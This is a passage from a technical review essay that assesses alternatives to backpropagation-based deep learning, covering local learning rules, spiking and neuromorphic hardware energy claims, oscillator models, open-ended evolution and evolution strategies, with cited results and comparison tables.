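The strongest result on a hard task came in June 2026, when Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a ten-layer network on all 1.28 million full-size ImageNet images (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*). The network's top five guesses missed the correct category for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% when the same network was trained with backpropagation. Both error rates are far above those of current image classifiers, but the comparison is fair because only the learning rule differed.

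Forward-forward has done less well. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) compared its own improved version with backpropagation on a matched network. The table gives the loss of accuracy relative to each paper's own backpropagation baseline. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.

| Test | Equilibrium propagation | Forward-forward |
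|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 0.2 points | not tested |
| ImageNet, full size | 1.5 points | not tested |

In Chen's artificial tests, where a random network supplied the labels, forward-forward went from slightly behind matched backpropagation with 5 categories to 2 points ahead with 50. But on photographs, it fell further behind as the number of categories grew. A new rule's success on artificial data is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on real data.

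The results for equilibrium propagation are more encouraging, but they don't show how the gap changes with scale, because the network for full-size images was also twice as deep as the others. None of these experiments trained a language model.

These learning rules haven't shown savings in computation or memory on ordinary chips either. Kerjan and colleagues found that a network worked best with about as many rounds of settling as it had layers. If their ten-layer network needed ten rounds, training probably took several times as much computation as backpropagation. Chen's version of forward-forward used more memory than backpropagation run on small portions of each batch, although forward-forward should save memory because it can discard one layer's activity before training the next. On a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, forward-forward used 7.90 gigabytes and processed 138 images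 a second, while backpropagation used 4.18 gigabytes and processed 157.

### Searching for a rule automatically

People designed all four rules by hand. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, have a computer search for one. For each layer, the computer lists simple products of nearby quantities, such as the layer's input, weights and output. A weighted sum of these products becomes that layer's own loss. The search then repeats three steps:

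1. Start a batch of networks with random weights and train each layer on its own loss.
2. Measure how well the networks perform the real task.
3. Use backpropagation through the whole training run to adjust how much each product counts.

Backpropagation finds the learning rule, which can then be used without it. The rule is also a formula that a person can read. One rule for the first layer included terms that depended on the second layer's activity, which gave the first layer a partial substitute for a backward error signal.

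Perin and colleagues can also vary the degree of locality. At degree 1, each layer uses only its own quantities, and at degree 2 it may also use those of the next layer. Degree 2 worked clearly better for classification, which supports earlier theoretical work suggesting that a network needs some backward signal to learn from labels. Degree 1 did about as well as degree 2 at reconstructing the input.

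The tests were very small. The classification task used only five digits and one row of 28 pixels from each MNIST image, and the network had 784 weights. The discovered rule reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% when the first layer kept its random starting weights. Setting the first layer with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, gave 68%. Finding the rule took about 4,200 rounds with 512 networks each, or more than two million short training runs. That much computation would make sense if a rule found on a small network worked on large ones, but performance and stability already suffered when Perin and colleagues doubled the first layer's width.

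### Fewer examples or cheaper hardware

One objection is that a rule approximating backpropagation will need just as much data. If two rules make nearly the same weight changes after each example, they will learn at nearly the same rate. Kerjan and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 support this. The shape of the learning curve depended on how many images the network saw between updates, but not on whether it used equilibrium propagation or backpropagation.

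Some advocates can accept the objection because they want cheaper hardware rather than faster learning. A local rule reduces communication between layers and lets all layers update at once. The extra rounds that slow down a graphics card could take very little time on a chip that settles through its own physics. However, Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether predictive coding networks would run efficiently on such hardware, and they use these networks mainly to test equilibrium propagation before applying it to physical systems.

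Others reply that a good local rule should not copy backpropagation exactly. In the worked example with the output fixed at the target, the hidden activity moved to 1.4 before any weight changed, so each weight's change took account of the other weight. Yuhang Song and colleagues, in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity* (2022), argue that this makes learning more efficient in situations animals face, such as having few examples or changing surroundings. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a doctoral thesis, analyses predictive coding as trust-region optimisation, a family of methods that limit each step to the range in which their approximations are reliable. *The Self-Assembling Brain* reports that SAM's learning also differs from plain gradient descent, as it rescales the updates in a way that can speed up learning.

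This reply is plausible in principle but has little support from large tests. On the shrunken ImageNet, Kerjan and colleagues got clearly worse results when they moved the output directly towards the target than with their best version of the weak pull. That version also used a different measure of error, which may explain the gap. Nobody appears to have shown that a local rule needs many times fewer examples than well-tuned backpropagation on a task of ImageNet's size.

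### Learning that never stops

Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, wants to change when learning happens more than how errors propagate. It starts from what Sequoia Capital calls the "big world hypothesis", that any agent's knowledge will always need updating because the agent is tiny compared with the world.

The best evidence for this programme concerns loss of plasticity, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn anything new. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell two ImageNet categories apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The tasks had not become harder, so the drop came from the network becoming worse at learning them.

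Continual backpropagation is a remedy for neural networks losing their ability to learn. It resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random weights after each example. With this change, the network appeared to keep its ability to learn indefinitely. Penalising large weights and adding small random changes to the weights also helped a good deal, so ordinary methods can solve part of the problem.

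Loss of plasticity is different from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make forgetting "totally curable". The ImageNet experiment doesn't show this, because it measured how well the network learned each new task, not how much it retained of earlier ones. Resetting a rarely used unit could erase something the network will need later. Learning a separate step size for each weight, the other part of Sutton's plan, addresses forgetting more directly, but Oak Lab has not published results at the scale of a language model.

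Continual backpropagation still runs backpropagation, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for each update. It would save computation if it let developers keep training one model for years instead of training a new one from scratch.

### AXIOM: learning without gradients

AXIOM goes further than the local rules, because it uses no gradients at all. Conor Heins and colleagues at the company VERSES introduced it in 2025 as a system that learns simple video games. It describes each frame as a set of objects and each object's motion as one of several simple patterns. After each observation, it updates the probability of each pattern by Bayes' rule:

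p(pattern | observation) ∝ p(observation | pattern) · p(pattern).

AXIOM refines a known pattern when an observation fits it and adds a new pattern when none fits. It also periodically merges redundant patterns. This method can use data very efficiently because the size of each update depends on how much evidence the system already has. In the simplest case, if nine measurements of an object's speed average 4.0 and the tenth is 5.0, the estimate moves to 4.1. A new observation changes a pattern much more if AXIOM has seen that pattern only once.

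AXIOM learned to play a range of games within 10,000 steps each, with far fewer parameters than a typical deep reinforcement learning system. It replaces the representation, the objective and the learning rule, so it differs more from large-scale deep learning than anything else in this section. But its developers also designed the games, which consist of a few simple objects on a plain background, and they built into the system the assumption that the world consists of such objects. As with hand-made languages for ARC-AGI, much of the efficiency may come from this match between the system and its tasks. Results on these games don't show whether the method could learn from ordinary video or text.

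### Dragon Hatchling and the elevenfold saving

Dragon Hatchling, from the company Pathway, is close to the opposite of AXIOM. It looks like a brain but learns by backpropagation. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe it as a network of neurons with a fixed set of connections and a temporary set. While the model reads, activity Y(i) in one neuron followed by activity X(j) in another strengthens the temporary connection σ(i, j) between them:

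σ(i, j) ← σ(i, j) + Y(i) · X(j).

Dragon Hatchling uses a local learning rule, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together", as its short-term memory, much as a Transformer uses attention. Its lasting knowledge is in fixed connections, which backpropagation sets during training. The model therefore belongs within large-scale deep learning.

Kosowski and colleagues report that their Dragon Hatchling model matched Transformers of the GPT-2 type, an old baseline, when both had the same number of parameters (10 million to 1 billion) and the same training data. They also found that Dragon Hatchling generally learned faster per token.

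The developers also tested how much the model depends on backpropagation by preventing errors from travelling back to earlier points in the text. The model could still model language to some extent, but it could no longer match concepts between languages when translating. Its loss on English text rose to between 0.75 and 1.05, worse than the 0.65 of a normally trained model that ignored the sentence it was supposed to translate. Brain-like wiring evidently didn't make up for the missing error signals, although they had not designed the model for this kind of training.

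Pathway's BDH-CQ, a later model in the same family with 150 million parameters, attracted a much larger efficiency claim. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported in August 2026 that it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. BDH-CQ stores a puzzle's examples in its temporary memory, then works on the answer in lists of numbers instead of writing out its reasoning in words. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argues in the interview *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026) that verbal reasoning is not the best way to reason.

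The figure of 11 comes from Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, and refers only to the first version of ARC-AGI. BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of the 400 public puzzles, using 0.85 seconds of graphics-card time on each, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. The OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort, scored 34.2% for $0.04 a puzzle. OpenAI then cut the price by 80%, to about $0.008, which is about 11 times the cost of BDH-CQ.

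| System | Score | Cost per puzzle | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ, main result | 29.5% | $0.0007 | chip time for the answer |
| BDH-CQ, another test in the same paper | 29.5% | $0.0027 | cost at the standard setting |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort, after the price cut | 34.2% | about $0.008 | OpenAI's selling price |
| Vakde's Transformer | 44% | $0.0017 | all training and answering |

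The comparison sets one company's computing cost against another company's price, which also covers overheads and profit. The two scores aren't equal, and BDH-CQ was trained on a large collection of ARC-style puzzles, while Luna is a general model. The paper elsewhere gives a higher cost for the same score, which reduces the ratio to 3. Vakde's 67-cent Transformer is a stronger baseline than Luna because it scored much higher and its cost includes training.

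BDH-CQ has one real advantage over Vakde's model in that it can solve a new puzzle without any change to its weights, and it never trained on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles. Outside auditors, who are also co-authors of the paper, reproduced its score without access to those weights. Engdahl and colleagues report that early experiments with 1 to 600 billion parameters show scaling like that of Transformers. If the scaling exponent is the same, any saving would remain a constant factor as the models grew, rather than rising to hundreds or thousands of times.

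## Spiking networks and brain-like chips: where the energy claims come from

Local learning rules would help most on machines where moving data takes most of the energy. Engineers have built such machines, called neuromorphic chips, mainly to run spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses and are silent most of the time. Advocates claim energy savings of twofold to more than a thousandfold. Many of these figures are estimates, and they depend heavily on what they omit and which conventional system they are compared with.

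### The spiking neuron

The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running total v of its input. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give the rule in this form:

v_{t+1} = λ · v_t − V · s_t + x_{t+1}, where s_t = 1 if v_t ≥ V, and 0 otherwise.

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes the total leak away over time. When the total reaches the threshold V, the neuron sends a spike (s_t = 1) and resets the total by subtracting V from it. The new input x is the sum of the weights of all connections on which a spike has just arrived.

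Suppose λ = 0.9, V = 1 and the input is 0.4 at every step. The total rises from 0.40 to 0.76 to 1.08, and the neuron fires. After the reset, the total starts again from 0.38. With an input of 0.05 per step, the total levels off at 0.5 and the neuron never fires.

This design can save energy in three ways. A conventional unit multiplies every input by a weight, but a spike always has the value 1, so a spiking neuron only adds the weight. A connection that carries no spike needs no calculation. A neuromorphic chip also stores the weights beside the circuits that use them, while a graphics card has to fetch them from separate memory. Intel's research chip Loihi 2, for example, has 120 small cores that hold their own weights and neuron states.

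### An energy estimate for one layer

Take a layer of 4,096 neurons with 4,096 inputs each, which makes 16.8 million connections. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) uses the customary figures of 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit multiplication and addition, and 0.9 for an addition alone. If the spiking network runs for T time steps and a fraction r of its neurons fire at each step, every connection needs T · r additions on average. With T = 5 and r = 10%, the layer uses

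- conventional: 16.8 million × 4.6 pJ = 77 microjoules
- spiking: 16.8 million × 5 × 0.10 × 0.9 pJ = 7.5 microjoules.

That is a tenfold saving. By this method, the saving disappears only when T · r reaches 5.1, which cannot happen in five time steps even if every neuron fires at every step. The method therefore favours any spiking network with five or fewer time steps, however active it is. *Attacking the Spike* used this method and obtained savings of 1.8 to 12.6 times for several image networks. The paper leaves out data movement and calls its result pessimistic because a neuromorphic chip might save energy there too.

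*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares spiking networks with a fairer baseline. A neuron that can fire at most five times can send only six different values, from 0 to 5. A conventional network needs just 3 bits per activation to match that, and multiplying 3-bit numbers takes far less energy than multiplying 32-bit ones.

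They also counted data movement. Each spike travels separately and needs an address, so sending it takes about 3 picojoules, a figure based on Intel's first Loihi chip. A conventional network can send its activations in a steady stream at about 0.25 picojoules per bit. In the same model, adding a weight takes 0.054 picojoules, so delivering a spike takes about 55 times as much energy as adding a weight. For the example layer, moving activations takes 25 microjoules in the spiking network and 13 in the 3-bit network.

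A spiking network and a conventional network use equal energy for arithmetic and weight access combined when 5.7% of the spiking neurons fire at each time step. This figure assumes five time steps, 4-bit weights and a conventional network in which 80% of activations are zero.

| Neurons firing per step | Spiking energy, arithmetic only, against a 32-bit network | Spiking energy with data movement, against a 3-bit network |
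|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51 times less | about 2.9 times less |
| 5.7% | 18 times less | equal |
| 10% | 10 times less | about 1.8 times more |

The first and last figures in the right-hand column are based on the assumption that spiking energy is proportional to the number of spikes, which is nearly true in this model at such low spike rates.

The break-even rate depends mostly on the energy used to move data. Yan and colleagues raised or lowered each energy figure by half in turn. Changing the figures for data movement put the break-even rate anywhere between 3.4% and 10.8%, while changing those for arithmetic shifted it by at most 0.05 percentage points.

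Most of the spiking networks examined were too active to save energy. An image classifier used 1% less energy than its conventional equivalent with three time steps, but 41% more with five. A language network with three steps, in which about a third of the neurons fired at each step, used 50% more energy than its conventional equivalent. A spiking version of the language model Llama-2 7B with 15 steps used 3.8 times as much. These results are also estimates, because they come from putting measured activity into an energy model, but they use a much better baseline.

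Other estimates disagree about total energy use but agree that spiking networks move more data. *STEP* (2025) found that a spiking Transformer needed slightly less energy for computation than a low-precision one, but more once memory access was included. *Joint A-SNN* (2023) also found that its spiking network used slightly more energy to move data, but calculated a large overall saving. That calculation assumes the conventional network uses 4.6 picojoules per operation, the figure for 32-bit arithmetic.

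### SpikingBrain

SpikingBrain is the best-known attempt to use spikes in large language models. Its developers report two advantages, neither of which comes from the spikes: it performs comparably to open conventional models with about 2% of the usual training data, and it starts answering more than 100 times sooner when the input is very long.

The 7-billion-weight version of SpikingBrain began as Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional model that had been trained on 18 trillion tokens. Pan and colleagues converted it and trained it on another 150 billion tokens, about 2% of the 10 trillion they consider typical for a new model. Including the inherited training, SpikingBrain was trained on slightly more data than Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 65.8% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The result shows that developers can convert a trained model with little additional training, but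 it provides no evidence that a spiking model learns from less data.

The speed comes from a different form of attention. Half the layers look back only over the latest 4,096 tokens. The other half use linear attention, which in its basic form adds each token to a memory S of fixed size:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_tᵀ v_t and o_t = q_t S_t.

The network computes k_t and v_t to store token t, and q_t to look up what it needs for the output o_t. The work per token stays the same as the text gets longer, unlike in standard attention.

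Given a million-token input on 32 Nvidia H100 graphics cards, SpikingBrain took 1.05 seconds to produce its first output token and Qwen2.5 took 27.9 seconds, a 26.5-fold difference. The hundredfold figure is for four million tokens. The developers could not run Qwen2.5 on an input that long, so they extrapolated its time from shorter inputs.

Pan and colleagues also tested the components separately on a smaller model, with an input of 128,000 tokens:

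| Version | MMLU | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.8% | 12.6 seconds |
| New attention only | 56.1% | 4.7 seconds |
| Spikes only | 61.2% | 12.6 seconds |
| New attention and spikes | 54.9% | 4.7 seconds |

The spikes made no difference to speed, because a graphics card processes them as ordinary whole numbers. The new attention produced the entire speedup, but it made the model somewhat less capable. In a related test, a model with this kind of attention found a fact hidden in an 8,000-token text 44% of the time, compared with 98% for the original. The developers expect better training data to narrow that gap. Like other forms of faster attention, the new attention is an improvement within large-scale deep learning.

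#### The energy figure

SpikingBrain's neurons are much simpler than the leaky neuron described above. The model divides each activation by a threshold, rounds the result to a whole number and writes that number in binary. Each 1 becomes a spike, so the number 5 (101 in binary) takes two spikes over three time steps. The average activation needs 1.13 spikes.

The claim that SpikingBrain could use 43 times less energy comes from comparing 1.13 spikes, which take 0.034 picojoules at 0.03 picojoules per addition, with a conventional 16-bit operation, which takes 1.5 picojoules. But a conventional 8-bit operation takes only 0.23 picojoules, so lower precision accounts for a factor of 6.5 and spikes for the remaining factor of about 6.8. The comparison covers only arithmetic, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes idealised hardware. A real chip would need extra circuits to detect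 and route spikes, and would often have to fetch the weights of silent inputs too, because memory delivers weights in blocks.

The estimated saving for the next version is much smaller. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) simulated a circuit for their spikes and found that it would use 46.5% to 48.1% less power than an 8-bit baseline. They also made an 8-bit floating-point version for ordinary graphics cards and measured a 2.5-fold speedup on inputs of 250,000 tokens. They built SpikingBrain2.0 by converting a conventional model, Qwen3-4B, and training it on 14 billion more tokens before fine-tuning.

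### Results from Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant hardware test for language models in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They adapted a 370-million-weight language model whose design suits the Loihi 2 chip well. Its main weights take only three values (−c, 0 and c), so it needs no matrix multiplications, and it replaces attention with a running memory. They ran one block of the network on one chip and estimated the figures for the full model from preliminary measurements.

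The main baseline was Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, running conventional models with 16-bit numbers. Every system handled one request at a time (a batch size of one). The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| System | Energy per generated token | Energy per input token |
|---|---|---|
| 370-million-weight model on Loihi 2 | 405 millijoules | 3.7 millijoules |
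| Llama-style model, 400 million weights, on Jetson | 719 to 1,200 | 6.8 to 11.7 |
| Qwen model, 500 million weights, on Jetson | 785 to 1,200 | 4.4 to 17.9 |
| 370-million-weight model on H100 | 9,800 to 10,100 | 0.9 to 6.1 |

Loihi 2 used roughly half as much energy per generated token as the Jetson, and generated tokens almost three times as fast. The comparison favors Loihi 2, because 8-bit or 4-bit versions of the Jetson's models would probably have used less energy. The model on Loihi 2 also scored lower, averaging about 40% on six language tests, against 51% for Qwen.

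Loihi 2's 24-fold advantage over the H100 in generating text depends on the batch size. A large graphics card handling a single request has to fetch all the model's weights to produce one token. With many requests, it can use each weight many times after fetching it once. It can also reuse weights when processing a long input, because the model can process the input tokens in parallel. At 16,000 tokens, the H100 used a quarter as much energy per input token as Loihi 2. Loihi 2 therefore looks promising for a small device with one user, but these results don't suggest that it would save energy in a busy data centre.

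*All On-Board* (2026) reports a much larger ratio for a smaller task. A network on Loihi 2 learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, with both the learning and the cart simulation running on the chip. Loihi 2 was more than 1,000 times as energy-efficient as an Intel Core i7-10870H, a laptop processor. It drew 1/600 as much power during training and completed each weight update 2.8 times as fast.

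This result was measured and includes training, which in most neuromorphic work runs on conventional hardware. But a laptop processor that draws 43 watts is poorly suited to such a tiny network. A low-power chip built for small 8-bit networks would be a fairer baseline. The researchers also tested a graphics card, which used about a thousand times as much energy as Loihi 2, but they didn't treat this as a direct comparison because the simulation and numerical precision differed.

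### Un-0: images from simulated oscillators

Unconventional AI, a company that has raised $475 million, wants to abandon digital arithmetic for part of the calculation and let a physical process do the work. In June 2026 it released Un-0, a family of image generators based on coupled oscillators. An oscillator is a device that repeats a cycle, and its phase θ is its current position in that cycle. In the basic Kuramoto model, on which Un-0 builds, each phase changes at the rate

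dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σ Kᵢⱼ · sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

Here ωᵢ is the natural speed of oscillator i, and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on oscillator i. If two oscillators have the same natural speed and K is positive, the one behind speeds up and the one ahead slows down until they move together. In a suitable circuit, the currents would do this without a processor calculating any sines.

According to the model page for Unconventional AI's *Un-0*, the system starts its oscillators at random phases, lets the phases influence one another, and decodes the final phases into a picture. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* that the six models have 1,024 to 16,384 oscillators. The company trained them on CIFAR-10 and a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet.

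The company's oscillators are all simulated in software that runs on conventional chips. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* describes an oscillator chip as a future goal. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* reports the thousandfold saving as a projection by the founder, Naveen Rao. In the company's slides, *The next substrate for intelligence*, Krishnamoorthy presents the same figure as a five-year target.

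Un-0 shows that a network of oscillators can generate recognisable images, which was not obvious beforehand. Whether a chip could do so efficiently depends on problems that a simulation can avoid, such as setting millions of coupling strengths accurately, coping with electrical noise and reading out the phases. The remaining conventional parts would also limit the saving. If oscillators replaced the parts that use 99% of the energy, and needed only a thousandth as much, the whole system's energy use would fall by a factor of about 91.

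### Sparsity and low precision on conventional chips

One objection to spiking hardware is that conventional chips can adopt its main advantages. They already run 8-bit and 4-bit networks, and they can store a network's weights beside the circuits that use them. Some designs also process one bit at a time and skip the zeros, much as a spiking chip skips silent neurons. Yan and colleagues compared spiking image networks with conventional ones that skip zero bits, and the spiking network used less energy in only one of twelve cases, by 0.2%.

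Advocates of neuromorphic computing reply that these comparisons assume today's hardware, when engineers should design the algorithm and the chip together. Krishnamoorthy points out that researchers use matrix multiplication because chips do it well, and chipmakers optimise for it because researchers use it. A promising alternative may therefore look inefficient only because nobody has built suitable hardware for it.

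Yan and colleagues provide some support for this reply. In their standard setting, sending a bit as a spike takes 12 times as much energy as sending it in a steady stream, and spiking networks beat ordinary low-precision networks in one of twelve cases. If better chips reduced that ratio to 4, spiking networks would win in eleven cases, and if spikes took no extra energy to send, they would win in all twelve. Spiking networks also won in seven of twelve cases, without any change to the chip, when each active neuron fired only once and conveyed its value by the timing of the spike.

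Designing the algorithm and hardware together could therefore make spiking networks the better choice for some tasks. But even in the most favourable of these hardware settings, the spiking network used at least 54% as much energy as the matching conventional network, a less than twofold saving. A thousandfold saving over an equally specialised digital chip would have to come from another source, perhaps the kind of physical computation Unconventional AI proposes.

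### Why cheaper answers don't mean faster research

Most of these energy figures are for inference, the use of a finished model. In the cost formula F/N + v, the savings lower v, the cost of each answer, but not the training cost F. Developers still train nearly all the larger spiking models on graphics cards with backpropagation. Training a spiking network directly over five time steps also takes roughly five forward and backward passes per example. SpikingBrain avoids this by treating all the steps as one during training, so it trains much like a non-spiking network.

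A chip that uses less energy per operation isn't necessarily faster, and researchers waiting for an experiment to finish need speed. Training is more like reading a long input than generating text, because the network can process all the tokens of a document at once. When reading a 16,000-token input, the H100 processed about 84,600 tokens a second and Loihi 2 about 6,600.

More efficient inference could still help research indirectly. A chip that generated text faster would shorten the part of reinforcement learning in which the model produces its attempts. A laboratory limited by its electricity supply could also use the power saved on inference to run more experiments, but those experiments would need conventional chips.

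## Open-ended evolution as a way to build AI

Researchers search for better AI designs by running experiments to improve a fixed measure, and chips that run networks on less power don't change that. Advocates of open-ended evolution want to replace this search with one that has no fixed goal. A population of designs would vary, compete and generate new problems, as living things do, and advocates expect general intelligence to appear eventually among the results. Most of the recent successes, however, come from evolution that improves a score people have chosen.

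### What makes a search open-ended

An open-ended process keeps producing new things, whereas an ordinary optimiser is finished once its score stops rising. Novelty alone doesn't make a process open-ended, since a random number generator also keeps producing new sequences.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the idea through an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

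- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ that is harder to predict, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: studying more items makes item T easier to predict, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition because the noise gets no harder to predict once the observer knows its statistics. One that keeps switching to unrelated patterns fails the second because past patterns don't help predict the next one. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo satisfies both conditions within Go, because people learned from its moves, yet further training kept producing strategies that beat them.

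A system can also be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, an agent that trained on 25 billion variants of simulated tasks, kept gaining surprising new skills for about a month before it levelled off. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of AdA's network.

### Why a fixed goal can mislead

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley gave the standard demonstration in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the search favoured robots that finished close to the exit. But the maze had dead ends near the exit, and the correct route first led away from it. Robots stuck in a dead end outscored those that had started along the correct route, so selection eliminated the robots whose descendants might have reached the exit.

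Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit. It scored each robot x by the average distance between its final position b(x) and the k nearest final positions of other robots:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ distance(b(x), b(xᵢ)).

Once many robots had finished in a dead end, finishing there scored low, and the search spread to other parts of the maze. Novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the search that rewarded closeness to the exit. But when Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could score well by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search failed in nearly every run.

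Quality-diversity methods reward both novelty and performance. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best design in each cell. For walking robots, the cells might represent how much a design uses each leg. A new design competes only with the current occupant of its cell, so a mediocre hopping robot can survive alongside an excellent runner and may later lead to a better design.

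POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves the problems as well. It maintains pairs, each with an obstacle course and a two-legged walker that is learning to cross it, and repeats three steps:

1. It changes some courses, for example by widening a gap, and keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
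3. It tests walkers on one another's courses and moves a walker wherever it beats the current one.

POET solved obstacle courses that the same training method could not solve from scratch. One walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground on one knee, and a direct attempt to improve the shuffle had stalled. After moving to a course with stumps, it learned to stand upright, and it then did better on flat ground too. But POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, so it would also have run out of new problems eventually.

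Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms, extended the idea to the whole of AI. It proposed automating the design of the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and the problems it trains on. Its main argument is that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in the history of machine learning. This is the clearest proposal for evolution as a successor to large-scale deep learning, but it does not rule out training each evolved network with backpropagation.

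### Evolution strategies: perturb, score, average

An evolution strategy is a much narrower method. It pursues a fixed goal and could replace backpropagation as the learning rule. Each step starts with a network whose weights form a long list θ:

1. Make N copies and add random noise to every weight, giving θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the disturbance.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its reward Rᵢ.
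3. Convert the rewards to standard scores, Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Move the original weights by the weighted average of the disturbances: θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ.

The method moves the weights towards random disturbances that raised the reward and away from those that lowered it. It needs no backward pass, which saves memory, and it works even when parts of the system have no useful derivative. Machines that share the work need to exchange only rewards, because each can recreate the others' disturbances from the same random seeds.

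The drawback is that the average is a very noisy estimate of the gradient. A random disturbance in a space of d weights has one component along the gradient and d − 1 components in irrelevant directions. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, show that if the reward changes linearly with the weights, the average step has a useful part of length α and a noise part of length

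α · √((d − 1)/N).

| Weights | Copies per step | Noise divided by signal |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 16 | 61 |
| 7 billion | 30 | 15,300 |
| 7 billion | 1,048,576 | 82 |

Reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes about as many copies of the network as it has weights. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient for a batch of data and takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

Dailey and colleagues used the method to fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, and it worked with only 30 copies. For most of the training, every disturbed copy scored worse than the original, but the original kept improving. Random changes to so many weights are nearly the same size, so they lower every copy's score by roughly the same amount, and subtracting the mean reward removes this shared loss. The remaining differences indicate which changes are better.

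Averaging also shrinks the damage much more than the benefit. If the damage grows with the square of the distance moved, it is proportional to σ² for a single copy and to α²/N for the averaged step. Dailey and colleagues used σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and N = 30. With these settings, the averaged step would produce half the gain of a typical good copy but only 1/120 of the damage.

Their experiments support this explanation. With much smaller disturbances, some copies did beat the original, but training was slower because noise in the rewards hid the useful differences. Moving a short distance towards the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than averaging them all.

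### Results on billion-weight models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) revived interest in the method with *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They fine-tuned seven language models on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 21 for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. They also reported that the evolution strategy usually needed less than 20% as many training examples as reinforcement learning to match its performance.

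A replication removed most of that advantage. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolutionary code with a different implementation of GRPO. Two models appear in both papers:

| Model and experiment | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
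| Llama, 1 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both experiments, while GRPO scored more than twice as high in the second as in the first. A weak GRPO baseline is therefore a likely explanation for the evolution strategy's original advantage, although the two evaluations may also have differed. Across four tasks and two models, GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by a few points.

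Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged the model's older skills. As training on Countdown continued, accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10% from its best level, while with GRPO it stayed stable. The evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, which is expected because its steps consist mostly of noise. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that this result comes from one model, one small training set and one test of older skills, so it may reflect overfitting.

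#### Low-rank perturbations

Large populations are impractical if every copy needs its own complete set of random changes. EGGROLL, which Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, builds the noise for each table of weights from two thin tables A and B:

E = (1/√r) · A Bᵀ.

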